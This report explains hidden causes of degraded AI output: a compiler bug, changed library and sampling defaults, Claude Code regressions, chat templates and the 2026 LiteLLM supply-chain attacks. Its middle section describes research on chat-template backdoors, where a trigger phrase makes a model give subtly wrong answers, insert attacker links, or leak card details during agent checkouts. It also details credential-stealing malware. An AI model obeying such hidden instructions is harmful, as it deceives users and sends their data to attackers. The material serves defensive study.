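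Anthropic does not explain what was wrong inside the compiler, but a different error, in an exact sorting operation, shows how small such a mistake can be. Cano and colleagues describe how XLA spread a list of 1,024 numbers across 128 lanes of the chip. Item 300 went to position 2 in lane 44 (2 × 128 + 44 = 300). When XLA converted positions back into item numbers, it calculated 2 + 44 × 8 and returned 354. In a language model, a mistake like this would attach the right probability to the wrong token.

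### Why the cause took weeks to find

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations before a release, has engineers try the changes by hand, and deploys to a small group first. These checks did not reveal the problem. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a test that grades only the final answer can miss a wrong token along the way. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests, as the routing fault did at first, can lower the share of correct answers by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between runs.

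Users began complaining in early August, about three weeks before the compiler error reached them. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. By then the three faults were causing different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's change in load balancing. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often lacked the examples to reproduce a fault.

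Compiler errors can also disappear when someone looks for them. To inspect a number in the middle of a merged block, an engineer would usually make the program write it to memory, which splits the block. In the rounding example from Google, the split forced the numbers into 16-bit storage, which restored the missing rounding and made the error disappear. A similar effect may explain why Anthropic's error depended on debugging tools, although the company does not say so. Cano and colleagues built a tool that pauses the chip and reads values inside a merged block without changing the instructions.

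Anthropic withdrew the new selection code from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It later noticed complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with the same error, and withdrew the code from that model on 12 September. Its engineers could not reproduce the error on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there too, as a precaution. Haiku 3.5 is therefore the only model on which Anthropic confirmed the error.

The company then switched to exact top-k, which it found no longer slowed the system prohibitively, and moved some other operations to 32 bits. This repair also changes outputs slightly, because tokens near the top-p threshold may now fall on the other side of it. Anthropic advised that a few users might benefit from adjusting their settings. After the misconfiguration, it added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions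 from broken ones, and promised to run continuous quality checks on the systems that serve customers and to build better tools for investigating user reports.

### Whether Google fixed the compiler

When Anthropic published its account on 17 September 2025, it was still working with Google's compiler team on a fix. Public sources do not show whether Google completed it. Cano and colleagues, who work on the compiler at Google, cite Anthropic's case as an example of the damage silent errors can do, but they do not say whether the fault is among the more than 142 they report fixed. The JAX documentation for the operation doesn't mention the fault. Outsiders can't check the code either. Toulme notes in *From JAX to VLIW* that Google's TPU compiler is closed-source, even though much of XLA is open.

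Neither Anthropic nor Cano and colleagues name another company that encountered the same error. The case shows that a shared compiler can corrupt a model's output, but one company's deployment is not evidence that other XLA users got wrong answers from this fault. Their programs may never have combined the batch sizes and neighbouring operations that triggered it, or may have done so without anyone noticing.

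Other compiler errors did reach other customers. Cano and colleagues report that one customer's evaluation results fell by a factor of 100 after a compiler update merged two operations. Another customer's search system silently lost about 30% of its top-ranked results. Google's daily tests had flagged both errors before the customers reported them, but the fixes were not yet in place. In September 2024, JAX quickly replaced a release because the release pinned a version of Google's TPU library that corrupted data in jobs spread over several groups of TPUs. PyTorch's compiler has also had serious errors, including one described by Li and colleagues that prevented OLMo, an openly published language model, from learning properly during training.

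Weak testing explains only part of the fault. Roune, who led software for an earlier generation of TPUs, argues in *Testing and Benchmarking of AI Compilers* (2025) that XLA has the most comprehensive tests of any machine-learning compiler. He blames Anthropic's fault on too little testing of a new operation, although Chern and colleagues had released that operation in JAX and TensorFlow three years earlier. XLA's developers run nearly 200,000 distinct test cases on various kinds of hardware. But Cano and colleagues explain that the possible combinations of merged operations, table sizes and tile sizes far outnumber any fixed set of tests. Their method takes blocks from programs that Google runs, compiles them with unusual settings and compares the outputs with those from the default settings. This method, artificial test programs and AI agents that search the compiler's code have together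 led to the 142 fixes, most of them for silent errors. Another 103 are under review.

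## Defaults and templates shipped with open models

A program's results also depend on settings that its user never chose. Functions in machine-learning libraries often accept a dozen or more arguments, and the library fills in a default value for each one the caller leaves out. If the maintainers change a default, the same script keeps running but may produce different results. Open language models also come with small files of default settings, which control how a program picks the next word and how it formats a conversation for the model.

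### Changed defaults in data-science libraries

Montandon, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 Data Science Libraries*, searched the source code of three Python libraries for notes about changed defaults. They found 93 changes, 77 of them in scikit-learn, 11 in pandas (a library for working with tables) and 5 in NumPy. Version 0.22 of scikit-learn alone introduced 43 of them.

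One of these was the change to γ, the similarity setting in the support vector classifier. To show its effect, Montandon and colleagues ran the same script with versions 0.21 and 0.22, training the classifier to sort about 18,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Accuracy rose from 5%, about the same as random guessing, to 82%.

The formulas for γ may explain why. Text data typically has one feature for each word in the vocabulary. Suppose there are 100,000 features, and each post's numbers are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The old default sets γ to 1/100,000, so two posts with no words in common have a similarity of exp(−2/100,000), or 0.99998, and the classifier can barely tell any posts apart. The new default also divides by the variance of the data, which is about 1/100,000, so γ is about 1. Posts with no words in common then have a similarity of about exp(−2), or 0.14.

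The argument that controls cross-validation changed most often, in 20 of scikit-learn's 77 cases. Cross-validation divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one and tests it on the part left out, repeating until every part has been used for testing. The default in scikit-learn's `cross_val_score` function went from three parts to five, so each model is trained on 80% of the data instead of 67%, which often improves the score slightly. A team that upgraded the library while working on its model could easily attribute the improvement to its own work.

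Montandon and colleagues then searched a 2020 collection of 847,881 public notebooks (documents that combine code with its results) for programs that relied on these defaults. They counted a notebook as exposed if it called one of the affected functions without setting the changed argument. By this measure, 35% of the notebooks that used scikit-learn were exposed, along with 21% of those that used pandas and about 0.1% of those that used NumPy. The researchers checked 384 matches by hand and confirmed 95%.

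These shares do not measure how many results changed. An exposed notebook may never be run again, and on some data the old and new defaults give the same answer. But an earlier study that Montandon and colleagues cite found that fewer than 14% of public notebooks declare which packages they need. Anyone who reruns a notebook that doesn't gets the defaults of whatever version is installed.

Version numbers do not consistently signal changed defaults. Scikit-learn changed defaults only in major releases, but pandas made most of its changes in minor ones. The pandas maintainers say it is "a judgement call" whether a change is a bug fix or an incompatibility.

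### Sampling settings from a model's own files

A serving engine also needs a default temperature and top-p threshold for requests that don't specify them. Many developers of open models publish recommended values in a file called `generation_config.json`, alongside the weights on Hugging Face. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model* (2025) gives a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p threshold of 0.9 for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

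The serving engine vLLM used to ignore this file unless the user asked for it. According to a comment in vLLM's example script *Basic With Model Default Sampling*, this kept the engine's behaviour consistent with earlier versions. Version 0.8.0 reversed the default, and vLLM's *openai compatible server* now warns that the server applies the file whenever it exists.

This did not affect users who set the values themselves, but it could noticeably change answers for others. Suppose an operator had been running Llama 3.3 70B at temperature 1 with no top-p threshold, and the model gave three possible next tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 0.6 changes these to 73%, 23% and 4%. The first two now add up to more than the 90% top-p threshold, so sampling discards the third and the probabilities become 76%, 24% and zero. The model's answers become more predictable, and it never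 chooses a token it would have chosen one time in ten, even though the weights and the operator's own code have not changed.

The new default is reasonable because a model's developers usually know which settings suit it, but it also makes answers depend on a file that the model's owner can edit. In *Update generation_config.json*, Hugging Face user chriswritescode proposed such an edit to stop a model from repeating itself on SGLang. If an owner makes a change like this, it can reach every vLLM operator who downloads the latest files and doesn't set their own values. The change can also make two companies that serve the same model give different answers if only one uses the file.

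vLLM did announce the change, under "Breaking Changes" in release notes that covered 523 commits. The same list included a new default for the random seed, which meant that users who wanted repeatable answers now had to set a seed explicitly. An operator who upgraded for speed or for support of a new model could easily miss both.

Engine developers sometimes change a default because the old one was faulty. According to Red Hat's *Release notes*, the company's version of the engine stopped using one fast sampling routine by default because it produced inconsistent results and errors in model output. vLLM's notes for version 0.29.0 list several more new defaults. One affects how graphics chips sharing a model combine their partial results, which might change how the engine rounds numbers.

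An upgrade can change what a number means without changing its name. In the forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a user reported worse reinforcement learning after upgrading vLLM. One participant found that the upgrade had changed the definition of the "processed" log-probabilities that vLLM returns with each token. The new version calculated them after discarding unlikely tokens, which makes the remaining ones look more probable. In the example above, that step alone raises the first token from 73% to 76%. Many reinforcement-learning programs use these numbers to decide how strongly to adjust a model, so the new definition could plausibly have caused the decline, but this finding does not prove that it did.

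### Claude Code's defaults and prompts in 2026

A company that controls both the model and the application can still have such problems. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that Claude's work had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes in the application and two related products. Anthropic says the changes did not affect the API, which other companies' programs use to access Claude.

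On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At the higher setting, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change inside the program and later made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the new default, and the change altered the results of many people who never made a choice about it. After more complaints, the company reversed the change on 7 April.

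The second problem came from an attempt to save money. A conversation left idle for more than an hour has usually dropped out of the cache, so resuming it costs more. On 26 March, Anthropic released code that shortened such conversations by removing Claude's earlier reasoning. The code was meant to do this once, but a bug made it remove reasoning again at every later turn. Claude kept editing files without a record of why it had made its previous edits, and users noticed it had become forgetful and repetitive. Like LiteLLM's July fault, the bug also made requests miss the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

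Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of tests. It occurred only in conversations that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. It later ran its review tool on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

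The third change was a system prompt instruction that Anthropic added on 16 April because Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. It limited the model to 25 words between actions and, in most cases, 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. Anthropic then ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic gives no margin of error for the drop, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

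Because the three changes started at different times and affected different users, together they looked like a general decline in the model. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation or reproduce the problems. It has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, introduce risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version of the program.

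### How a chat template works

With an open model, some of this hidden text comes from a file shipped with the weights. A language model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, and a small program called a chat template assembles that sequence from the separate messages. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a templating language that supports conditions and loops.

For a conversation with the system instruction "Answer briefly" and the question "What is the capital of France?", a typical template begins with a marker for the start of the text. It then adds a marker that opens the system's turn, the words "Answer briefly", and an end-of-turn marker. It adds the question in the same way, with a marker that opens the user's turn. Finally, it adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model completes that turn with "Paris" and an end-of-turn marker, at which point the serving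 engine stops.

Many of these markers are special tokens, each with its own entry in the model's vocabulary, and the model learned their meaning during training. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models all use different ones. If a template leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may add to the user's question instead of answering it. If the end-of-turn marker is missing, the model has less information about where the question ends. The start-of-text marker can appear twice if the template writes one and the program that converts text into tokens adds another. The model may rarely have seen two in a row during training, so its answers may get worse, but the program reports no error.

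A wrong format can also weaken a model's safety training. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which using a different format from the one used in training led models to comply with requests they would normally refuse.

An incorrect template may have affected InternVL3, an open model that reads images. In the forum thread *Using InternVL3 to perform OCR tasks yields worse results in vLLM*, a user reported that the model recognised text much less accurately on vLLM than on another engine, LMDeploy, with nearly the same settings. A reply, probably automated, attributed the difference to an incorrect chat template in the model's Hugging Face files and said that the developers had since corrected it. This is weak evidence about the cause, especially as the user had already checked that the template loaded correctly. As is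 typical of such faults, the model ran normally, and the user noticed the difference only by trying a second engine.

### Backdoors in chat templates

A template can contain conditions, so someone can also write one to handle some conversations differently. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) described how an attacker could use such conditions to hide instructions in models distributed as GGUF files. A GGUF file combines a model's weights, usually quantized, with its template and other settings. Model developers often publish only the full-precision version, and volunteers convert it. According to Fogel and colleagues, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026.

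The attacker downloads one of these files, replaces the template and publishes the result. If *T* is the original template and *m* the conversation, the altered template *T*′ produces

*T*′(*m*) = *p* + *T*(*m*) if the latest user message contains the trigger

*T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*) otherwise

where *p* is a hidden instruction placed at the top, ahead of the operator's own system prompt. The addition takes fewer than ten lines, in a template that may run to hundreds.

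A backdoor in the template can work without any change to the weights. A condition in the template detects the trigger and inserts an instruction, which the model follows as if the operator had written it. A backdoor planted during training, by contrast, requires the weights themselves to detect the trigger and produce the unwanted behaviour. Checking only the weights would therefore not reveal a backdoor in the template.

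Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. In one experiment, the phrase "please answer precisely" triggered a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, using the original or altered template with or without the phrase.

| Model | Accuracy with original template, no trigger | Accuracy with altered template and trigger |
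|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% |

The wrong answers were fluent and often close to the truth. One model gave 1881 instead of 1884 as the year Nikola Tesla moved to the United States. In the other two conditions, accuracy stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original on average. The phrase probably accounts for most of that difference, because without it the two templates produce identical text.

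Larger models in the Llama and Qwen2.5 families were more vulnerable than smaller ones, which fits the idea that the attack relies on a model's ability to follow instructions. Fogel and colleagues also found that vulnerability correlated with a separate measure of instruction-following, but they do not claim to have shown that one causes the other.

In a second experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. With the trigger, the models did so in about 90% of answers when the address was visible, 81% when hidden in a comment and 67% when encoded. Without the trigger, they never did. The main tests used the engine llama.cpp. The researchers repeated them on Ollama, vLLM and SGLang with only three of the models, and success rates differed by less than 5% on average. Similar results are to be expected, since all four engines run the template before the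 model processes anything.

*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a closely related attack on chat models used to classify text, in which the template adds a backdoor instruction to the system prompt.

The consequences can be more serious if the model controls an agent, a program that takes actions for its user. Fogel and colleagues altered the template of a model that operated a web browser to add a backdoor that activated when a checkout page asked for card details. In all four test purchases, the agent sent fake card details to the researchers' own server and then completed the order as usual. It sent nothing in three tasks that never reached a checkout.

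On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for attacks on agents, the backdoor succeeded in 61% of triggered cases with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. The researchers say Qwen3-8B usually failed to carry out the hidden instruction because it concentrated on the user's task or ran out of room for its reasoning, not because it refused. A defence that marks emails and web pages as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the instruction was in the system prompt. In a second set of tests, one defence cut the success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent could no longer complete any of its ordinary tasks. The paper's claim that the attack bypassed every defence is therefore slightly too strong, although this defence would be unusable in practice.

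These experiments added the trigger to every question meant to activate the backdoor. A real attacker would have to guess which phrases the intended victims use, and a phrase common enough to reach many people would also give them more chances to notice something wrong.

### Scanners, platforms and responsibility

The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face to see whether its security scanners would catch them. The scanners look for known malware, files that run unsafe code when a program loads them, and other weaknesses in model files. The scanners raised no warnings, and the researchers then removed the models. None of the scanners was designed to judge what a template's instructions would make a model do.

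In 2024 a security researcher reported that a malicious template could run arbitrary code on the computers of people who used llama-cpp-python, a Python version of llama.cpp. The package's developers responded by restricting what templates could do. A backdoor that only adds text needs none of the restricted features, so it still works on the repaired version.

There is no sign so far that attackers have used this method widely. *Trust at Inference Time*, by James Hodgkinson of the software company Splunk, describes a survey of about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026. After removing duplicates and grouping similar entries, he was left with about 50 templates worth inspecting, none of them malicious. When the template on a model's page differed from the one in its file, the reason was usually style or compatibility with another program. He called the risk "plausible but currently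 unexploited". However, Pillar Security's *from discovery to large scale validation* counts around 2,600 models with distinct templates in the same month. Hodgkinson's survey may have grouped many variants together, which would make a rare malicious one easier to miss.

Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025. A week later, the company decided that it was not a vulnerability in its system. It called the problem an issue with how its site displays templates and said it would consider it in future versions. LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running open models, replied that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download.

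Users can't easily take on that responsibility if they don't know that the file contains a program. Those who do know can compare its template with the one the original developer published. The comparison would reveal an extra condition, but also the many harmless changes that organisations make, such as adding their own instructions. Some of these additions improve safety. When Fogel and colleagues put protective instructions in both the template and the system prompt, models refused malicious requests 12.5% more often on average and still answered every harmless one. Operators can also avoid the bundled template. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* lists an option for loading a template from a separate file, so they can use a copy from the model's original developer.

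## Build and workflow files used to publish altered packages

A file from its original developer is usually safer than a stranger's copy, except when an attacker controls the system the developer uses to publish software. This happened to LiteLLM twice in 2026. In March, attackers stole a publishing token, a secret that works like a password, and uploaded two malicious releases to PyPI. In October, an attacker took over the company's release pipeline, which built, signed and published a malicious package just like an ordinary release.

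Release pipelines are attractive targets because they combine outside code with valuable secrets. The steps in a workflow file run on a computer called a runner, which uses tools from many developers. If the team keeps its publishing token in an environment variable, a named value available to programs on the runner, any of those tools can read it.

PyPI does not compare an uploaded package with the project's public source code. Whoever can upload a package therefore decides what users install, even if the public code is clean.

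### March: from a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attack began when attackers moved the version tags of Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security, to malicious code. HackerNoon dates this to 19 March and attributes it to a group called TeamPCP. A workflow that requested the scanner by its usual version number then received code that sent the runner's secrets to the attackers, although nobody had edited the workflow file. Four days later, the group did the same to all 35 tags of KICS, a scanner from Checkmarx.

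LiteLLM's pipeline ran the Trivy scanner without pinning it to a fixed version. *Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's founders (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists this as one of three causes. The pipeline also ran all its steps in one shared environment and kept long-lived credentials for PyPI and two other registries in environment variables. Trivy could read all of these credentials, though it needed none of them. Pinning Trivy to a commit hash would have kept the pipeline on the old, harmless code. Running the scan in a separate environment would have kept the publishing token out of Trivy's reach even if the scanner's code was malicious.

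Sources disagree about where the theft happened. HackerNoon places it on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running workflow files. LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff, who are in a better position to know, say everything ran on CircleCI, a competing service. If they are right, the altered scanner may have reached LiteLLM by a route other than the rewritten tags, which workflows on GitHub normally use. The company has said that, to its best understanding, Trivy was the cause of the attack, and it hired Google's security firm Mandiant to confirm the source.

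At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and version 1.82.8 soon after. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) notes that the official repository contained no matching release. LiteLLM also found no malicious code on its main branch. The company says the versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, while FutureSearch calculated 46. LiteLLM still advised anyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC to check their systems. PyPI had deleted both versions by then.

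The official Docker image was not affected because its build instructions pinned LiteLLM's dependencies and did not use the malicious packages. Users who built their own images during those hours with instructions to install the newest version of LiteLLM did not have this protection.

The malware collected login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, it could also install a backdoor that regularly checked for more programs to download, and on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a group of machines, it tried to start a copy of itself with high privileges on every machine.

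The scale of the theft became clearer in August. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another company, CloudSEK, counted almost 2,500 exposed organisations. A company's domain in the archive suggests that the malware collected something connected with that company, but does not show that the attackers entered its systems.

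### Why an unused package can run code

Code in a Python package normally runs only when a program imports (loads) it. The malicious code in version 1.82.7 was in the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway, so it ran only when a program imported that file. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file, `litellm_init.pth`, which Python runs even if no program imports LiteLLM.

Each time Python starts, it first runs a standard component called `site`, which works out where to find installed packages. `site` searches the folder of installed packages for files whose names end in `.pth`. Most of these files only list other folders to search, but Python runs any line that begins with `import` as code. Some development tools use this to prepare the environment. Python then looks for a file called `sitecustomize.py`, meant for an administrator's local settings, and runs that too. It opens the program the user asked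 for only after these steps.

A package can include such files, and the installer will copy them into the right folder. Suppose a data scientist installs a plug-in that brings in LiteLLM, and the next day runs a short script that adds up a column of numbers. The malicious code runs before the script's first line, even though the script doesn't mention LiteLLM. A search of the company's own programs for `import litellm` would miss this machine. A separate Python environment on the same machine, with its own package folder, would not run the file, but once the code is running, it can read any file that the user can read.

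Checking for the malware can also start it, because the installer `pip` is a Python program. LiteLLM's instructions in March began with the command `pip show litellm`, which would have run the startup file again on a machine with version 1.82.8. In October the company instead told affected users to delete the malicious files from the command line before they started Python or `pip`.

The malicious startup file in the March attack launched a second Python process, which read the same file when it started and launched a third, and so on. This runaway copying exposed the attack.

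### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM replaced its credentials, deleted about 6,000 old branches that an attacker might have used, and pinned the outside components in its GitHub workflows. It built a new pipeline with separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. The pipeline published its first release, version 1.83.0, on 30 March. The company also compared its releases since version 1.78.0 with the public source code and found them clean.

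One of LiteLLM's main changes was to adopt trusted publishing, in which maintainers specify on PyPI which repository and workflow may publish their project. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed statement identifying the workflow. PyPI checks the statement and returns a publishing token that soon expires, so there is no permanent token to steal. LiteLLM also began signing its Docker images with Cosign, a digital signature tool. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that an image has not changed since LiteLLM signed it.

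IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that by October the company was also running releases from a private repository, preventing anyone from moving existing Docker version tags, and allowing only an account tied to one laptop in its office to publish.

These measures were well suited to the March attack, in which outsiders used a stolen token to upload packages and bypassed the company's pipeline. But they depended on the pipeline building the right code. Trusted publishing confirms which workflow a publishing request came from, and a signature confirms that a file came from someone who could use the signing key. Neither detects whether an attacker has edited the workflow.

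### October: the official pipeline publishes malware

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the company's account, traces the October attack to a mistake on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM added a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system whose AI agents propose changes to code. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and identified the exposed keys they needed to revoke. But nobody revoked the master key, which still worked on 10 October, 136 days later. Overwriting a commit doesn't make its contents secret again, since anyone may have copied them, and GitHub can keep the old version available to people who know its hash.

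The attacker used the key to enter the Agent Platform, which held a GitHub token. LiteLLM had given the agents this token so they could propose changes on GitHub. It came from the personal account of one of the owners of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, rather than from a separate account with limited rights, so it gave the attacker full control of every LiteLLM repository. GitHub had issued the token after the owner passed a two-factor login, so the attacker did not need the second factor. The token also let the attacker skip the extra login that GitHub usually requires before sensitive changes.

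The attacker then used workflow files to collect more secrets, creating branches in LiteLLM's internal repositories and adding workflows that sent out every token available to the runner. Someone who can add a workflow file to a repository can often read the secrets its runners hold. The added workflows gave the attacker tokens from two engineers with maintainer rights and access to several other internal systems. Activity on those systems suggested that the attacker was looking mainly for keys to AI models.

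With several identities, the attacker could propose a change as one engineer and approve it as another, so that it looked like normal teamwork. The attacker first tried to change the release repository this way, but LiteLLM's protections blocked the change because it lacked the necessary approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the repository's protection and push the change directly, which was more likely to attract attention.

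The change redirected the release workflow to a different copy of the source code. LiteLLM's real repository belongs to the organisation `BerriAI`, and the attacker's belonged to `Berri-AI`. Help Net Security reports that the hyphenated name appears in the build records of the resulting Docker image. A person reading the workflow file could easily overlook the extra hyphen, but a program that checked the name against an approved list would catch it.

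Publishing still required approval. Normally an engineer starts a release, and the account tied to the office laptop approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers publish, so that it could deliver bug fixes more often. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it, then used a third account to delete the workflow records.

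Jensen and Wang point out that an owner could have removed the laptop requirement anyway, so the temporary rule probably helped hide the attack rather than making it possible. Requiring two people to approve a release also offers little protection when one attacker holds both people's tokens.

The pipeline then packaged the attacker's code, signed it and published it as version 1.107.0. The workflow was still running in a repository PyPI trusted and had access to the signing process. The official source tag for version 1.107.0 was clean, so someone reading LiteLLM's public code that morning would have found nothing wrong.

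This account replaced an earlier one. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM believed that the attacker had entered another internal system through a recently patched weakness and found the GitHub tokens in that system's logs. The company had noticed that Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a response, which a gateway may then record. Several news reports repeated this explanation. Two days later, Jensen and Wang wrote that some early assumptions were wrong or incomplete, and traced the first token to the Agent Platform instead. Outsiders can check the package and the build records, but they mostly have to rely on the company for what happened inside its systems.

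### How far the two attacks reached

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| How they reached PyPI | Direct upload with a stolen token | LiteLLM's own release pipeline |
| Time on PyPI | 40 to 46 minutes | 101 to 104 minutes |
| Downloads from PyPI | 46,996 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker images | Unaffected | Malicious for up to 2 hours 33 minutes |

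In October, the malicious package appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC. LiteLLM says it was available until 13:23, but The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites the security company Wiz as saying it was quarantined at 13:20. The Docker images followed at 11:46, including those tagged `latest` and `main-stable`, mutable tags that many users follow to get the newest version automatically. LiteLLM's ban on moving version tags could not protect these users, because these two tags are meant to be moved to newer versions.

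Several security companies detected the attack within six minutes of publication, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). LiteLLM learned of it only shortly before 13:00 UTC, before 6 a.m. in California. The images on GitHub's registry became unavailable at 13:51. Those on Docker's registry remained until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people with access to it. Most of the exposure therefore came after outside companies had found the malware.

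Martin (2026) writes in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users. The only published count behind that estimate seems to be Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. As in March, repeated automated installations may account for many of these. None of the published figures include Docker downloads, which would add to the total.

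The two download counts are similar, but the October package was available for more than twice as long. Downloads of the malicious versions averaged about 1,020 a minute in March and about 475 in October. At LiteLLM's reported rate of 95 million downloads a month, all versions together would normally get about 100,000 downloads in March's 46 minutes, so the malicious ones made up nearly half. Help Net Security gives a rate of 23 million a week for October, or roughly 235,000 in 103 minutes, of which the malicious version made up about a fifth.

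More users may have pinned LiteLLM or delayed their upgrades after the first attack. The comparison is rough because downloads vary by hour and a few large automated systems could shift the share considerably.

The October malware searched even more widely than the March version. It took cloud credentials, saved browser logins, cookies, and the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex, Claude and Cursor. It also tried to read the database in which a LiteLLM gateway stores its owner's keys for AI providers. Researchers at the security company Socket caution that the code shows what the attacker wanted but does not prove that the attempt succeeded on any particular gateway.

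About four and a half hours later, Wiz saw the attacker using some of the stolen credentials to test which AI models they could reach on Amazon Bedrock through AWS accounts. Criminals call this "LLMjacking", which means running models on an account whose owner pays the bill. Martin counts the four and a half hours from the package's upload, while Help Net Security counts them from the theft of the data.

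### LiteLLM's response after October

LiteLLM locked its public registries and removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one it was confident the attacker had not reached. It also began revoking every token for every internal system and outside service, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had seen. This addressed the failure in May, when staff had identified the right key but left it active.

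LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. In mid-November it switched to keyless signing, in which the workflow receives a temporary certificate for each release, so the company stores no permanent key that a thief could copy and use to sign files elsewhere. Keyless signing alone would not have stopped the October attack, because a hijacked workflow can also request a valid certificate.

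On 27 October LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry whose users get fixes for the most severe weaknesses before the public release. The company argued that attackers with AI agents can quickly use a published fix to work out how to exploit the weakness. That may be a good reason for early access, but it concerns a different kind of attack from publishing altered packages. Early access also means that people who use only the public version get those fixes later.

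In October, LiteLLM's business customers who installed from an earlier private channel did not receive the malicious version, which went only to the public registries. But a private registry can still distribute a malicious package if the same compromised pipeline supplies it.

In November, LiteLLM announced changes to its release schedule and a trial of a version with long-term support. If these changes lead to fewer urgent releases, they could reduce the pressure on the company to relax its approval rules, which it did in the week of the attack. Later that month, it reported that the security firm Trail of Bits had helped it strengthen its software and that more fixes would follow. It is too early to judge how well the new measures work, and those adopted in March also looked strong until an attacker obtained an owner's token.

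### Earlier attacks on build systems

Several older cases had already shown that a build can introduce code missing from a project's public source. One involved XZ Utils, a compression library that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for about two years, became a maintainer, and published versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 in February and March 2024. Their release archives, from which Linux distributions commonly build the library, contained an altered build script that was not in the repository. The rest of the backdoor was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files. During the build, the script extracted the hidden code and added it to the library. On some systems the SSH remote-login service loads that library, so the backdoor would have let the holder of a particular secret key run commands there. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer,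 discovered it after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux distributions.

In December 2024, attackers used a build cache to insert malicious code into packages from Ultralytics, which develops the YOLO image-recognition models. A build cache stores files from one workflow run so that later runs don't have to download or build them again. The attackers proposed a change to the project from a branch whose name contained commands, and one of the project's workflows ran those commands when it copied the name into a command line. That workflow could not publish packages, but it could write to a cache that the release workflow also used. The release workflow later loaded the attackers' files and built them into versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, which mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. Ultralytics used trusted publishing,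 and PyPI accepted both packages because they came from the approved workflow. The attackers then uploaded two more malicious versions with an old PyPI token that the project had never revoked.

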